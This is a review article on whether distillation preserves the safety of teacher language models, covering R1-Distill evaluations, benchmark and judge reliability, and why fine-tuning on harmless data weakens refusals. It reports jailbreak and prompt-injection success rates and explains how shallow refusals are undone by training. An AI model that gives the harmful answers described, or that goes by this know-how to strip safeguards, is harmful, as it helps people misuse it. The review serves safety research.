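# Whether distillation preserves the safety properties of teacher models

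## What is distillation, and what would it mean for safety to survive it?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because a large language model is expensive to run and a small one trained on its answers can often do a particular job nearly as well.

The student usually starts with the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of an existing model, called the starting model. Some starting models have only been pretrained, which means they have learned to continue text from a very large collection of it. Others have also been trained to act as assistants, which usually includes learning to refuse dangerous requests. This difference matters for safety because a student can lose safe behavior during distillation only if its starting model already had it.

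### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and repeats. A teacher can therefore provide both the text it writes and the probabilities it computes at each step.

The simplest form of distillation uses only the text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, ran a large translation model over a set of sentences, kept its best-scoring translation of each, and trained a small model on the results as if they were ordinary training data. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

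$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the student's probability. The loss is low when the student gives the teacher's answer a high probability. Since this needs nothing from the teacher except its answers, anyone who can send prompts to a model can do it.

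An older method, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trains on the probabilities themselves. Their reasoning was that a model's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may think it very unlikely that a BMW is a garbage truck, but it should think it far less likely still that the BMW is a carrot. Write $c$ for the text so far, $V$ for the vocabulary, and $q(a \mid c)$ and $p(a \mid c)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $a$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split into two parts:

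$$L_{\text{CE}}(c) = -\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\log p(a \mid c) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are and does not depend on the student. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a \mid c) \log \frac{q(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)}$, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Minimizing the cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimizing the KL divergence.

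Suppose a reply to some harmful request can only begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". In this invented example, the teacher gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the teacher's entropy is about 0.33 and the divergence is about 0.37. Training reduces the divergence by moving the student's probability of "Sorry" toward 0.9. A student trained only on the teacher's text would probably get "Sorry" from a single sample, and would need many samples to learn that the teacher begins with "Sure" one time in ten.

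Both methods usually train the student on text that some other writer produced. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and an early slip can take it somewhere no training example covered. Song and Zheng give the worst case: a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's text can cost an amount that grows as $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, so long answers suffer most. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write. In the version of Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, the student answers the prompt, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position of that answer, and training narrows the gap:

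$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs are averages over prompts and over the student's own answers, $|y|$ is the answer's length, and $D$ measures how much the student and teacher disagree. $D$ can be either the forward KL divergence above or the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, and a small student that tries to cover it all may give weight to tokens the teacher would hardly ever produce. Reverse KL penalizes tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which makes the student more reliable but less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the task. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation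 of Large Language Models* (2026), most implementations score only the token the student actually wrote. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older approach to watching a grandmaster play, and the on-policy one to having a teacher grade your own moves.

All of these losses are averages over the prompts in the training set. If the prompts are mathematics problems, the loss doesn't measure whether the student responds to a request for a bomb recipe as the teacher would, and any change in the student's refusals is a side effect of training.

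Side effects can be large, though. Hinton and colleagues once removed every 3 from the data they used to distill a classifier of handwritten digits. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they corrected a single number in its output layer, it read 98.6% of them correctly, never having seen one in training. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes refusals will come along with the mathematics, and worrying for anyone who fears the same of flaws. (A digit classifier is a long way from a chatbot, and this one had the teacher's full probabilities to learn from.)

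### From 2015 to the reasoning models

Rich Caruana and collaborators had already compressed a group of models into one small model when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation. Hinton and his colleagues used it to train a speech recognizer that kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models. Researchers applied the method to translation in 2016. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) set off a wave of imitation models. The Stanford group trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $600. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Such imitators can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, as Thinking Machines notes from a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the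 Chinese company DeepSeek presented a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and used some 800,000 examples from it to train smaller open models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training small models first on teacher-written text and then with on-policy distillation. Much of the appeal is that distillation takes less compute. By Qwen's figures, which Thinking Machines reprints, on-policy distillation brought a small model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6%.

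### What "safety" covers, and where it sits

Researchers most often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but safety includes other properties too. A model can also over-refuse, rejecting harmless questions because they contain an alarming word. An honest model states what it has grounds to think is true and admits what it doesn't know. Calibration is narrower and easier to check, since about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. Tests such as BBQ measure bias with questions that invite stereotypes about age, religion, disability and other traits. Finally, a model should describe itself correctly, including who made it. These properties don't necessarily change together, so a student could keep refusing harmful requests but become poorly calibrated.

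Part of a deployed assistant's safety also comes from outside the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, separates model-level defenses, such as safety training, from system-level defenses, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Only the safety learned in training is stored in the model's weights.

DeepSeek published a rare comparison of R1 with and without the safety system used in its own service. The system checks each user message against a list of keywords. If one matches, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the exchange against eleven written standards, and the system decides whether to retract the answer. Anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without this system. On 1,120 of the company's test questions, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and refused 5.6% of the time. With the system, unsafe answers fell to 8.5%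 and refusals rose to 27.3%. The HarmBench safety score, where higher is safer, rose from 35.0 to 89.3.

Distillation cannot copy a keyword list or a reviewing model, because neither is in the teacher's weights. At most, a student might learn to imitate the refusal messages that a filter leaves in the collected text. Alpaca's public demo ran behind OpenAI's content filter, and Taori and colleagues expected users to get around it once the weights were released. They also wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures for the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises the same worry in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that outsiders who distill a company's model against its terms can reproduce its capabilities without its protections.

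The distinction also affects how to read a comparison. DeepSeek's tables list other companies' models with whatever safeguards their services ran. A reader who compares a student's bare weights with figures like those would wrongly blame distillation for losing a filter that was never part of the student's teacher.

### Transfer, retention and inheritance

"Does distillation preserve safety?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Let $A$ be a model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which it gives a harmful answer. A lower $A$ means a safer model.

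- **Transfer:** is the student as safe as its teacher? On this measure, is $A_{\text{student}} \le A_{\text{teacher}}$?
- **Retention:** is the student as safe as its starting model? Is $A_{\text{student}} \le A_{\text{start}}$?
- **Inheritance of faults:** does the student have a fault that the teacher has and the starting model lacked, and that the same training with a sound teacher would not have produced?

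Suppose the teacher's rate of harmful answers is 30%, the starting model's is 10% and the student's is 25%. The student passes on transfer because it is a little safer than its teacher, but it fails on retention because it is two and a half times as likely as the starting model to give a harmful answer. These rates don't settle the question of inheritance. The student may have learned its harmful behavior from the teacher, or the extra training may have weakened its refusals in a way that would have happened with any teacher. To tell which, researchers would need to train another student in the same way from a safer teacher.

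Retention matters most when developers distill into a finished assistant, because a model that was only pretrained has few refusals to lose. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested retention in finished assistants in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They used harmless instructions to distill larger models into small assistants from the same families. In the ordinary chat format, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student's score on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8%, where higher is less safe. Its score on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, rose only from 7.3% to 8.8%. JailbreakBench alone would have suggested that the student's safety had mostly held.

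### How researchers measure it

A safety benchmark is a list of requests that a model ought not to fulfil. HarmBench has 510 of them, on subjects from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright. Testers send the requests plainly or wrap them in a jailbreak, a rewording meant to get past refusals. They collect the answers, and a judge marks each one. For a given harmful behavior $y$ and $N$ test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the attack success rate is

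$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer carries out the behavior and 0 if it does not.

Published studies often fail to meet the conditions for comparing two such rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that both rates must estimate the same quantity and that the judge must detect what the tester means by harm. They liken the usual failure to comparing one drug's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on answer length alone could shift the rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens in its evaluations, so a 512-token limit could easily cut a reasoning model off before it answers.

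Judges are a bigger problem. Most are language models, either trained to grade answers or simply prompted to do so. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked several against human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three prompted chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If a student's true rate of harmful answers were 40%, the weakest prompted model would report about 2% and the best about 26%, ignoring false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found mostly the opposite error. On 6,442 human-checked samples from adversarial tests, judges overstated the attacks' success and on average did only slightly better than chance. Because judges err in both directions, no standard correction can fix older results. Using the same judge for the teacher, starting model and student helps if it errs equally on all three, but it may not,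 because distillation into a reasoning model considerably changes how answers look. Without its external safeguards, R1 scored 58.0 on HarmBench with its reasoning hidden and 35.0 with the reasoning shown.

The kind of failure also matters. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of the model's poor HarmBench result to intellectual property questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Supplying the lyrics is a failure under the benchmark's rules, but few people would consider it as serious as helping someone make a weapon.

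A low attack success rate does not by itself show that a model is safe, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one so damaged by training that it writes nonsense. *XSTest* (2023) supplies safe prompts that a model should answer. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on automated safety review, gives a typical example, which is asking how to "kill a process" on a computer. XSTest pairs these prompts with unsafe requests, so a model cannot do well on both by reacting to keywords. In DeepSeek's own tests, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers at similar rates (9.0% and 10.7%), but o1 refused 50.4% of the questions and Claude 3.6%. Those questions were sensitive, so many of the refusals may have been reasonable. Testers also have to give a student harmless questions to find out whether it has become safer or merely less willing to answer.

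## Are open distilled reasoning models less safe than the models they were built from?

They are usually less safe, though the size of the drop varies widely from test to test. Most of the evidence concerns the six R1-Distill models that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Because of how DeepSeek made them, only one of the six allows a real before-and-after comparison.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained the student models. The company assembled 804,745 examples, about 49% mathematics, 26% code and 22% general material such as creative writing, role-play and factual questions. For the reasoning examples, it had a model write several solutions to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Much of the general material came from the data behind DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek then trained each student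 on the full set two or three times, using only supervised fine-tuning (training on written answers, with the text loss given earlier).

R1 had more training than its distilled students. It finished with a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. A second model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, scored R1's replies to risky questions. The students had no such round. Their reasoning examples came from an earlier version of R1 that hadn't yet been trained with the safety rewards, so those rewards couldn't have affected the students through the examples.

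DeepSeek built five of the six students from models that had only been pretrained (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B). It built the sixth, which has 70 billion parameters, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an assistant that Meta had already trained to refuse dangerous requests.

### A weakly protected teacher

R1 was not an especially safe model to learn from. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) sent 200 HarmBench requests to R1 and V3. Llama-Guard, a model trained to flag harmful text, flagged 30.0% of R1's answers and 18.0% of V3's. Two much smaller assistants did better, with 13.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.5% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. R1 and V3 differed most on chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful answers 46.4% of the time and V3 3.6%. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench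 score to copyright questions, but that can't explain the gap here because these 200 requests had no copyright category.

(V3 is not R1's starting model. DeepSeek trained both from the same pretrained model, so they differ in what came afterward.)

DeepSeek's own tests also found R1 less safe than V3. R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the external filter, compared with 17.6% for V3. When the testers added jailbreak instructions to the questions, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. A different collection of jailbreaks succeeded less often on R1 (73.9%) than on V3 (84.6%). R1 was also safer on AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. But in tests where a user tries to get malicious code run, R1 behaved safely only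 49.6% of the time, compared with 82.2% for V3. R1 seems to be less safe than V3 in some areas, especially cybersecurity, but not in all of them.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and its six distilled students, and found that the students were mostly much less safe than R1. On StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that a model should refuse, R1 answered safely 84.7% of the time, while the students ranged from 19.2% for the smallest to 55.3% for the largest. Larger students were generally safer, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student (42.8%) did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama student (46.6%). The gap between R1 and its students was much narrower on 250 jailbreak prompts. R1 answered 62.8% of them safely and the students between 48.8% and 67.2%, with the 70-billion-parameter student slightly ahead of R1.

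Those scores come from one answer per request, which makes the students look safer than they are. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five answers to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests. About 60% of the 70-billion-parameter student's answers were safe, but all five were safe for only a third of the requests, so someone who asked five times would have got at least one harmful answer to each of the other two thirds.

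On plain requests, the students fail the test of transfer, scoring about 30 points or more below their teachers. This gap doesn't measure whether the students kept their own earlier refusals, since most of them rarely refused before distillation.

### Six students and six assistants

The widest comparison comes from China Unicom, a telecoms company. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all six students on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark in two parts. The first part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can recognize risky content, such as discrimination or a violation of someone's rights. The second part consists of risky questions that a model should decline, and measures how often the model refuses (RR-1), responds responsibly with some positive guidance (RR-2), or gives a harmful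 answer (HR).

On average, the students recognized risky content 74.00% of the time, against 76.17% for the comparison models. Their refusal rate was 59.36% against 60.65%, and their responsibility rate was 50.65% against 55.58%. They did better on harm rate (HR), giving harmful answers 3.13% of the time against 5.58%. The paper reports this drop in the same sentence as the drops in the two refusal measures, so it is easy to misread as another loss.

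The averages combine very different results for individual models. Each cell in the table gives the comparison model's percentage first and the student's second.

| Student | Comparison model | Risk identification | Refusal rate | Responsibility rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 51.50 → 54.44 | 58.96 → 58.96 | 49.24 → 47.08 | 15.77 → 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 70.01 → 66.50 | 64.15 → 60.48 | 62.20 → 49.03 | 7.13 → 3.02 |
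| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.18 → 76.45 | 60.69 → 59.40 | 44.71 → 50.76 | 3.67 → 3.02 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.64 → 81.88 | 63.93 → 59.40 | 63.71 → 50.54 | 0.00 → 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.68 → 82.13 | 63.71 → 62.85 | 63.28 → 52.70 | 0.00 → 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 87.43 → 82.58 | 52.48 → 55.08 | 50.32 → 53.78 | 6.91 → 3.46 |

Zhang and colleagues call the comparison models the students' base models, but according to DeepSeek, that is true only of the last row. The other five students started from pretrained models, and their comparison models are the Instruct versions, which are finished assistants made from those same pretrained models. Those five rows can help someone choose between two models to download, but they can't show that distillation reduced safety. Zhou, Jiang and Zhang's teams all left out the comparison that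 could show this, between each of the five students and the pretrained model it started from.

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students did worse than their comparison models on every measure, and both went from no harmful answers to about 1%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student did better on three of the four measures. Zhang and colleagues think the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data may have made up for the small amount of Chinese in Llama's earlier training data. More than half of the fall in the average harm rate comes from the smallest student, whose comparison model was the most harmful of the six. Discrimination was the only subject where all six students were worse at recognizing risky content, by 2 to 25 points.

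The team then trained all six students, and R1 itself, on about 50,000 more examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning traces. The students' average risk identification rose to 83.12%, their refusal rate to 66.92% and their responsibility rate to 65.88%, while the harm rate fell to 1.55%. All four figures are better than the Instruct models' averages. The cost in ability was modest. Across the seven models, scores on a mathematics benchmark changed by between −3.1 and +1.1 points, and coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The new examples dealt with some of the same subjects as the benchmark, including discrimination, so a different test might show smaller gains. (One of the paper's headline figures is also wrong. The text says the refusal rate rose by 18.39 points across the seven models, but the table has it going from 60.54% to 68.93%, which is 8.39.)

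### The one direct comparison

Of the six students, only the 70-billion-parameter one can be used to study how distillation changes a model already trained as an assistant. Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on it and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it was built from. The table shows how often each model behaved safely. The paper reports attack success rates for the last two rows, which are subtracted from 100 here so that higher is safer in every row.

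| Test | Size | Starting model (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench policy prompts | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Attempts to get malicious code run | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 74.9 | 61.0 |

The student did worse on five of the six tests, but the five results aren't equally strong evidence. The difference on cyberattacks was 18 prompts out of 377, which could be chance. In the phishing test, the starting model had already attacked its target in 96% of conversations, so there was little room to do worse. The large drops in safety were on malicious code and prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions meant to override the developer's. Nearly all of the drop on prompt injection came from direct injection, which succeeded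 33.7% of the time against the student and 15.8% against the starting model. The two models had identical rates for indirect injection.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the student was less safe "consistently in all the safety tests", but in their jailbreak test it resisted more often than its starting model. Jailbreaks may be a poor test for a regression, because good ones work on nearly every model. When Marjanović and colleagues had R1 write jailbreaks, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 73.0%, about the same as R1's own 72.5%.

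The losses also depended on the subject. On AirBench, the starting model was more than 20 points safer than the student on security risks and on what the benchmark calls operational misuse, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. In the Chinese study, the same student became much worse at identifying discrimination. These results seem to conflict, but the tests measure different things. In the Chinese study, the model has to pick out offensive content from a list, while on AirBench it has to respond to requests to produce it.

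The student fully answered 94.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, slightly fewer than the starting model's 96.8%, so it did not become more willing to answer harmless questions in exchange.

Counting unsafe answers also doesn't measure how useful they are to someone with bad intentions. Zhou and colleagues had two scoring models rate the helpfulness of answers to AirBench questions that the student and the original model had both answered unsafely. The student's answers scored higher and tended to be more detailed and better organized. In the phishing conversations, its social skills scored 1.96 out of 5, up from 1.61. A distilled reasoning model also shows its reasoning, which can contain the harmful details even when the model refuses to answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked how to break into the United Nations' networks discusses phishing and compromised suppliers, then notes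 that this is illegal and declines. When the judge looked only at the reasoning, the student's safety rate on AirBench was 40.4% instead of 46.0%.

Jiang and colleagues compared the same student and starting model on 350 pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged the starting model's answer safer 45.7% of the time and the student's safer 32.3% of the time. They also compared the student with Llama-3.1-70B, the pretrained model behind Meta's assistant, and the student gave the safer answer 76.6% of the time. The student therefore appears to have kept much, but not all, of Meta's safety training.

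Zhang and colleagues found that the student's answers in Chinese were safer than its starting model's. It refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers, though it was worse at identifying risky content. Its refusal rate rose from 72.2% to 81.2% on questions about violations of values but fell from 25.9% to 19.8% on questions about discrimination.

### Newer models

Newer and smaller students show similar losses, with exceptions. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) covers students from four model families, using bias questions that a model can decline to answer. Any further training might disturb a model's refusals, so the researchers added a control that the R1 studies lack. They trained other models in the same way on the same prompts, but with answers written by people instead of a teacher. They then looked at questions that a reference model had refused. Where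 that model refused reliably, both kinds of training produced stereotyped answers to those questions many times more often than asking the reference model again. Distillation had the larger effect with every random seed. The overall refusal rate barely changed, so comparing that rate alone would have missed the effect. Where the reference model seldom refused, distillation produced stereotyped answers no more often than asking the reference model again.

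*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to distill safe behavior, rather than mathematics, into Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT. The first attempt made all three students easier to jailbreak. When the researchers used only simple refusals as training data, the jailbreak success rate fell by 1.71 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.67 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but still rose by 6.98 points for Gemma-2-2B-IT. All three students got worse at school mathematics with both sets of training data.

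The available teachers have also changed. DeepSeek's update of R1, R1-0528, was still weak on safety. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives it a 30.0% success score on 120 harmful prompts, where lower is safer. Qwen3-235B scored 12.5% when it answered directly and 30.0% when it reasoned first. Since the weights were the same both times, some of the gap between an assistant and its reasoning student may come from the reasoning itself. Much safer teachers were available by early 2026. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to only 0.33% of direct requests, although the related V3.2-Speciale did so for 11.67%. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the figures don't measure how much DeepSeek improved. None of these models is a distilled student, but a developer who distills from V3.2 has a teacher that refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, while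 the makers of the R1-Distill models had no such teacher.

### How large and how consistent is the drop?

The three teams report a total of eleven before-and-after safety measures for the 70-billion-parameter student. Seven got worse and four got better, and three of the four improvements were on Chinese questions. The largest loss was 27 points, on malicious code, and the largest gain was under 8 points, on jailbreaks. The much smaller Llama student that Budathoki and colleagues trained on harmless instructions also had uneven results, with a large loss on HarmBench and hardly any on JailbreakBench. A developer who distills into a finished assistant should therefore expect some loss of safety on direct English requests, but can't use the loss on one benchmark to predict the loss on another. These studies don't show whether the five students built from models with only pretraining are less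 safe than those models.

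## Why does training on harmless teacher outputs weaken refusals?

Most distillation data contain nothing dangerous, yet DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student lost some of its starting model's refusals after training mainly on mathematics and code. This is partly because the training loss doesn't measure refusals, so training can weaken them without penalty. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it does.

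### What the loss leaves out

To see this exactly, split the loss into harmless and harmful prompts. Write $D(x)$ for the share of the training set that prompt $x$ makes up, $\ell_x(p)$ for how much the student $p$ disagrees with the teacher on that prompt, and $H$ for the set of harmful requests. Then

$$L(p) = \sum_{x \notin H} D(x)\,\ell_x(p) + \sum_{x \in H} D(x)\,\ell_x(p)$$

If the training set has no harmful requests, $D(x) = 0$ for everything in $H$, and the second sum is zero whatever the student does. Two students that give identical answers to every harmless prompt therefore have equal losses, even if one refuses all harmful requests and the other fulfils them all, so minimizing the loss does not favor the safe one. On-policy distillation has the same problem, because the developer still picks the prompts even though the student writes the answers.

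Adding a few harmful prompts makes the loss depend slightly on whether the student refuses, but a developer would hardly notice the effect. In the earlier invented example, the teacher began its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time. A student that began with "Sure" 99% of the time would have a divergence of about 3.8 at that token. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, this adds less than 0.004 to the average divergence.

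Still, we can't tell from equal losses which of the two students training will produce. A starting model that already refuses would keep refusing if training didn't change that behavior. Including harmful prompts in the training data doesn't guarantee safety either, as the failed first attempt in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* showed.

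### Updates that spill over

A neural network uses the same weights for many things, so an update meant to improve its mathematics can also change how it responds to a request for a bomb recipe. Let $R_x(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ refuses the harmful request $x$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L$, and to a first approximation

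$$R_x(\theta - \eta \nabla L) - R_x(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla R_x(\theta) \cdot \nabla L(\theta)$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the step that improves the task also makes the refusal less likely. Under this approximation, the probability of refusal stays the same only if the gradients are at right angles.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary instruction data, then sent them 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, a dataset whose answers another model wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. This was distillation in its simplest form, but refusals can also weaken without a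 teacher. Training on Dolly, a dataset whose answers people wrote, raised the rates nearly as much, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes over the data didn't always. Qi and colleagues suggested that the damage might occur because the model forgets its safety training, or because learning to be more helpful works against learning to refuse.

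In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a reason why refusals might be easy to forget. Assistants differed from the pretrained models behind them mostly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began these answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, though it had never had safety training. The model had already learned in pretraining that a text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline.

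The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Anything that restores that token then restores the whole answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

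Training on harmless data also changes those first tokens greatly. An assistant has learned to open with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but examples in many datasets start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few positions. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates also disturb the openings of refusals. In their tests, ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%.

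The results of a simple change to the training support their suspicion. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the rate of harmful responses after training on summaries was 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarized just as well. After training on a second task, writing database queries, it was 3.3% instead of 15.4%. Gemma, which they trained with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, became almost no less safe on either task. At least some of the damage in these experiments came from early training steps that were too large, which a careful developer could avoid.

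Training can make refusals less shallow. The same team trained Llama on 256 examples that begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. That version lost less safety during later training on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing the order of the safety examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, its models suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training.

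### How much does the method of training matter?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report a far larger loss in a newer model. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the rate after the same 100 examples was 2.4%.

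An independent experiment supports the LoRA result. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the model's answers to harmful requests averaged 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

The safety collapse under full training is less surprising because the training also damaged the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues correctly emphasize that safety fell further than ability, but a developer would probably reject such a student before testing its refusals.

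LoRA's protection also weakened with more data. After 5,000 examples, Llama's attack success rate with LoRA was 44.8%, although its MMLU score had dropped only three points, to 65.3%. This is the more worrying result for distillation, because a developer could accept a small drop in MMLU without noticing that the student had also lost many of its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose much less under the same training, from 7.3% to 9.1%.

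The choice of examples matters too, though researchers disagree about how much. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients. A model trained on 100 of these answered more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% for one trained on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which suggests that capability-focused distillation may weaken refusals, since it uses a lot of mathematics.

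In the full-training experiments of Guo and colleagues, however, random examples did nearly as much damage, producing an attack success rate of 76.2%. Even the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety raised the rate to 52.7%. The choice of examples probably matters most when training is gentle enough that random data leaves refusals intact.

This also means that checking gradients before training isn't enough. The formula above describes a single small step, and the gradients change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) works out the consequences mathematically. Training can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still curve into them later. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time:

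$$\text{loss of safety} \propto t^4$$

A curve like that starts slowly and then accelerates, but most of the measured damage to Llama-2 came in the first ten steps. This doesn't refute the theorem, because attack success rate isn't the same quantity as the theorem's measure of safety. The theory may describe long, gentle training better than the sudden losses in these experiments.

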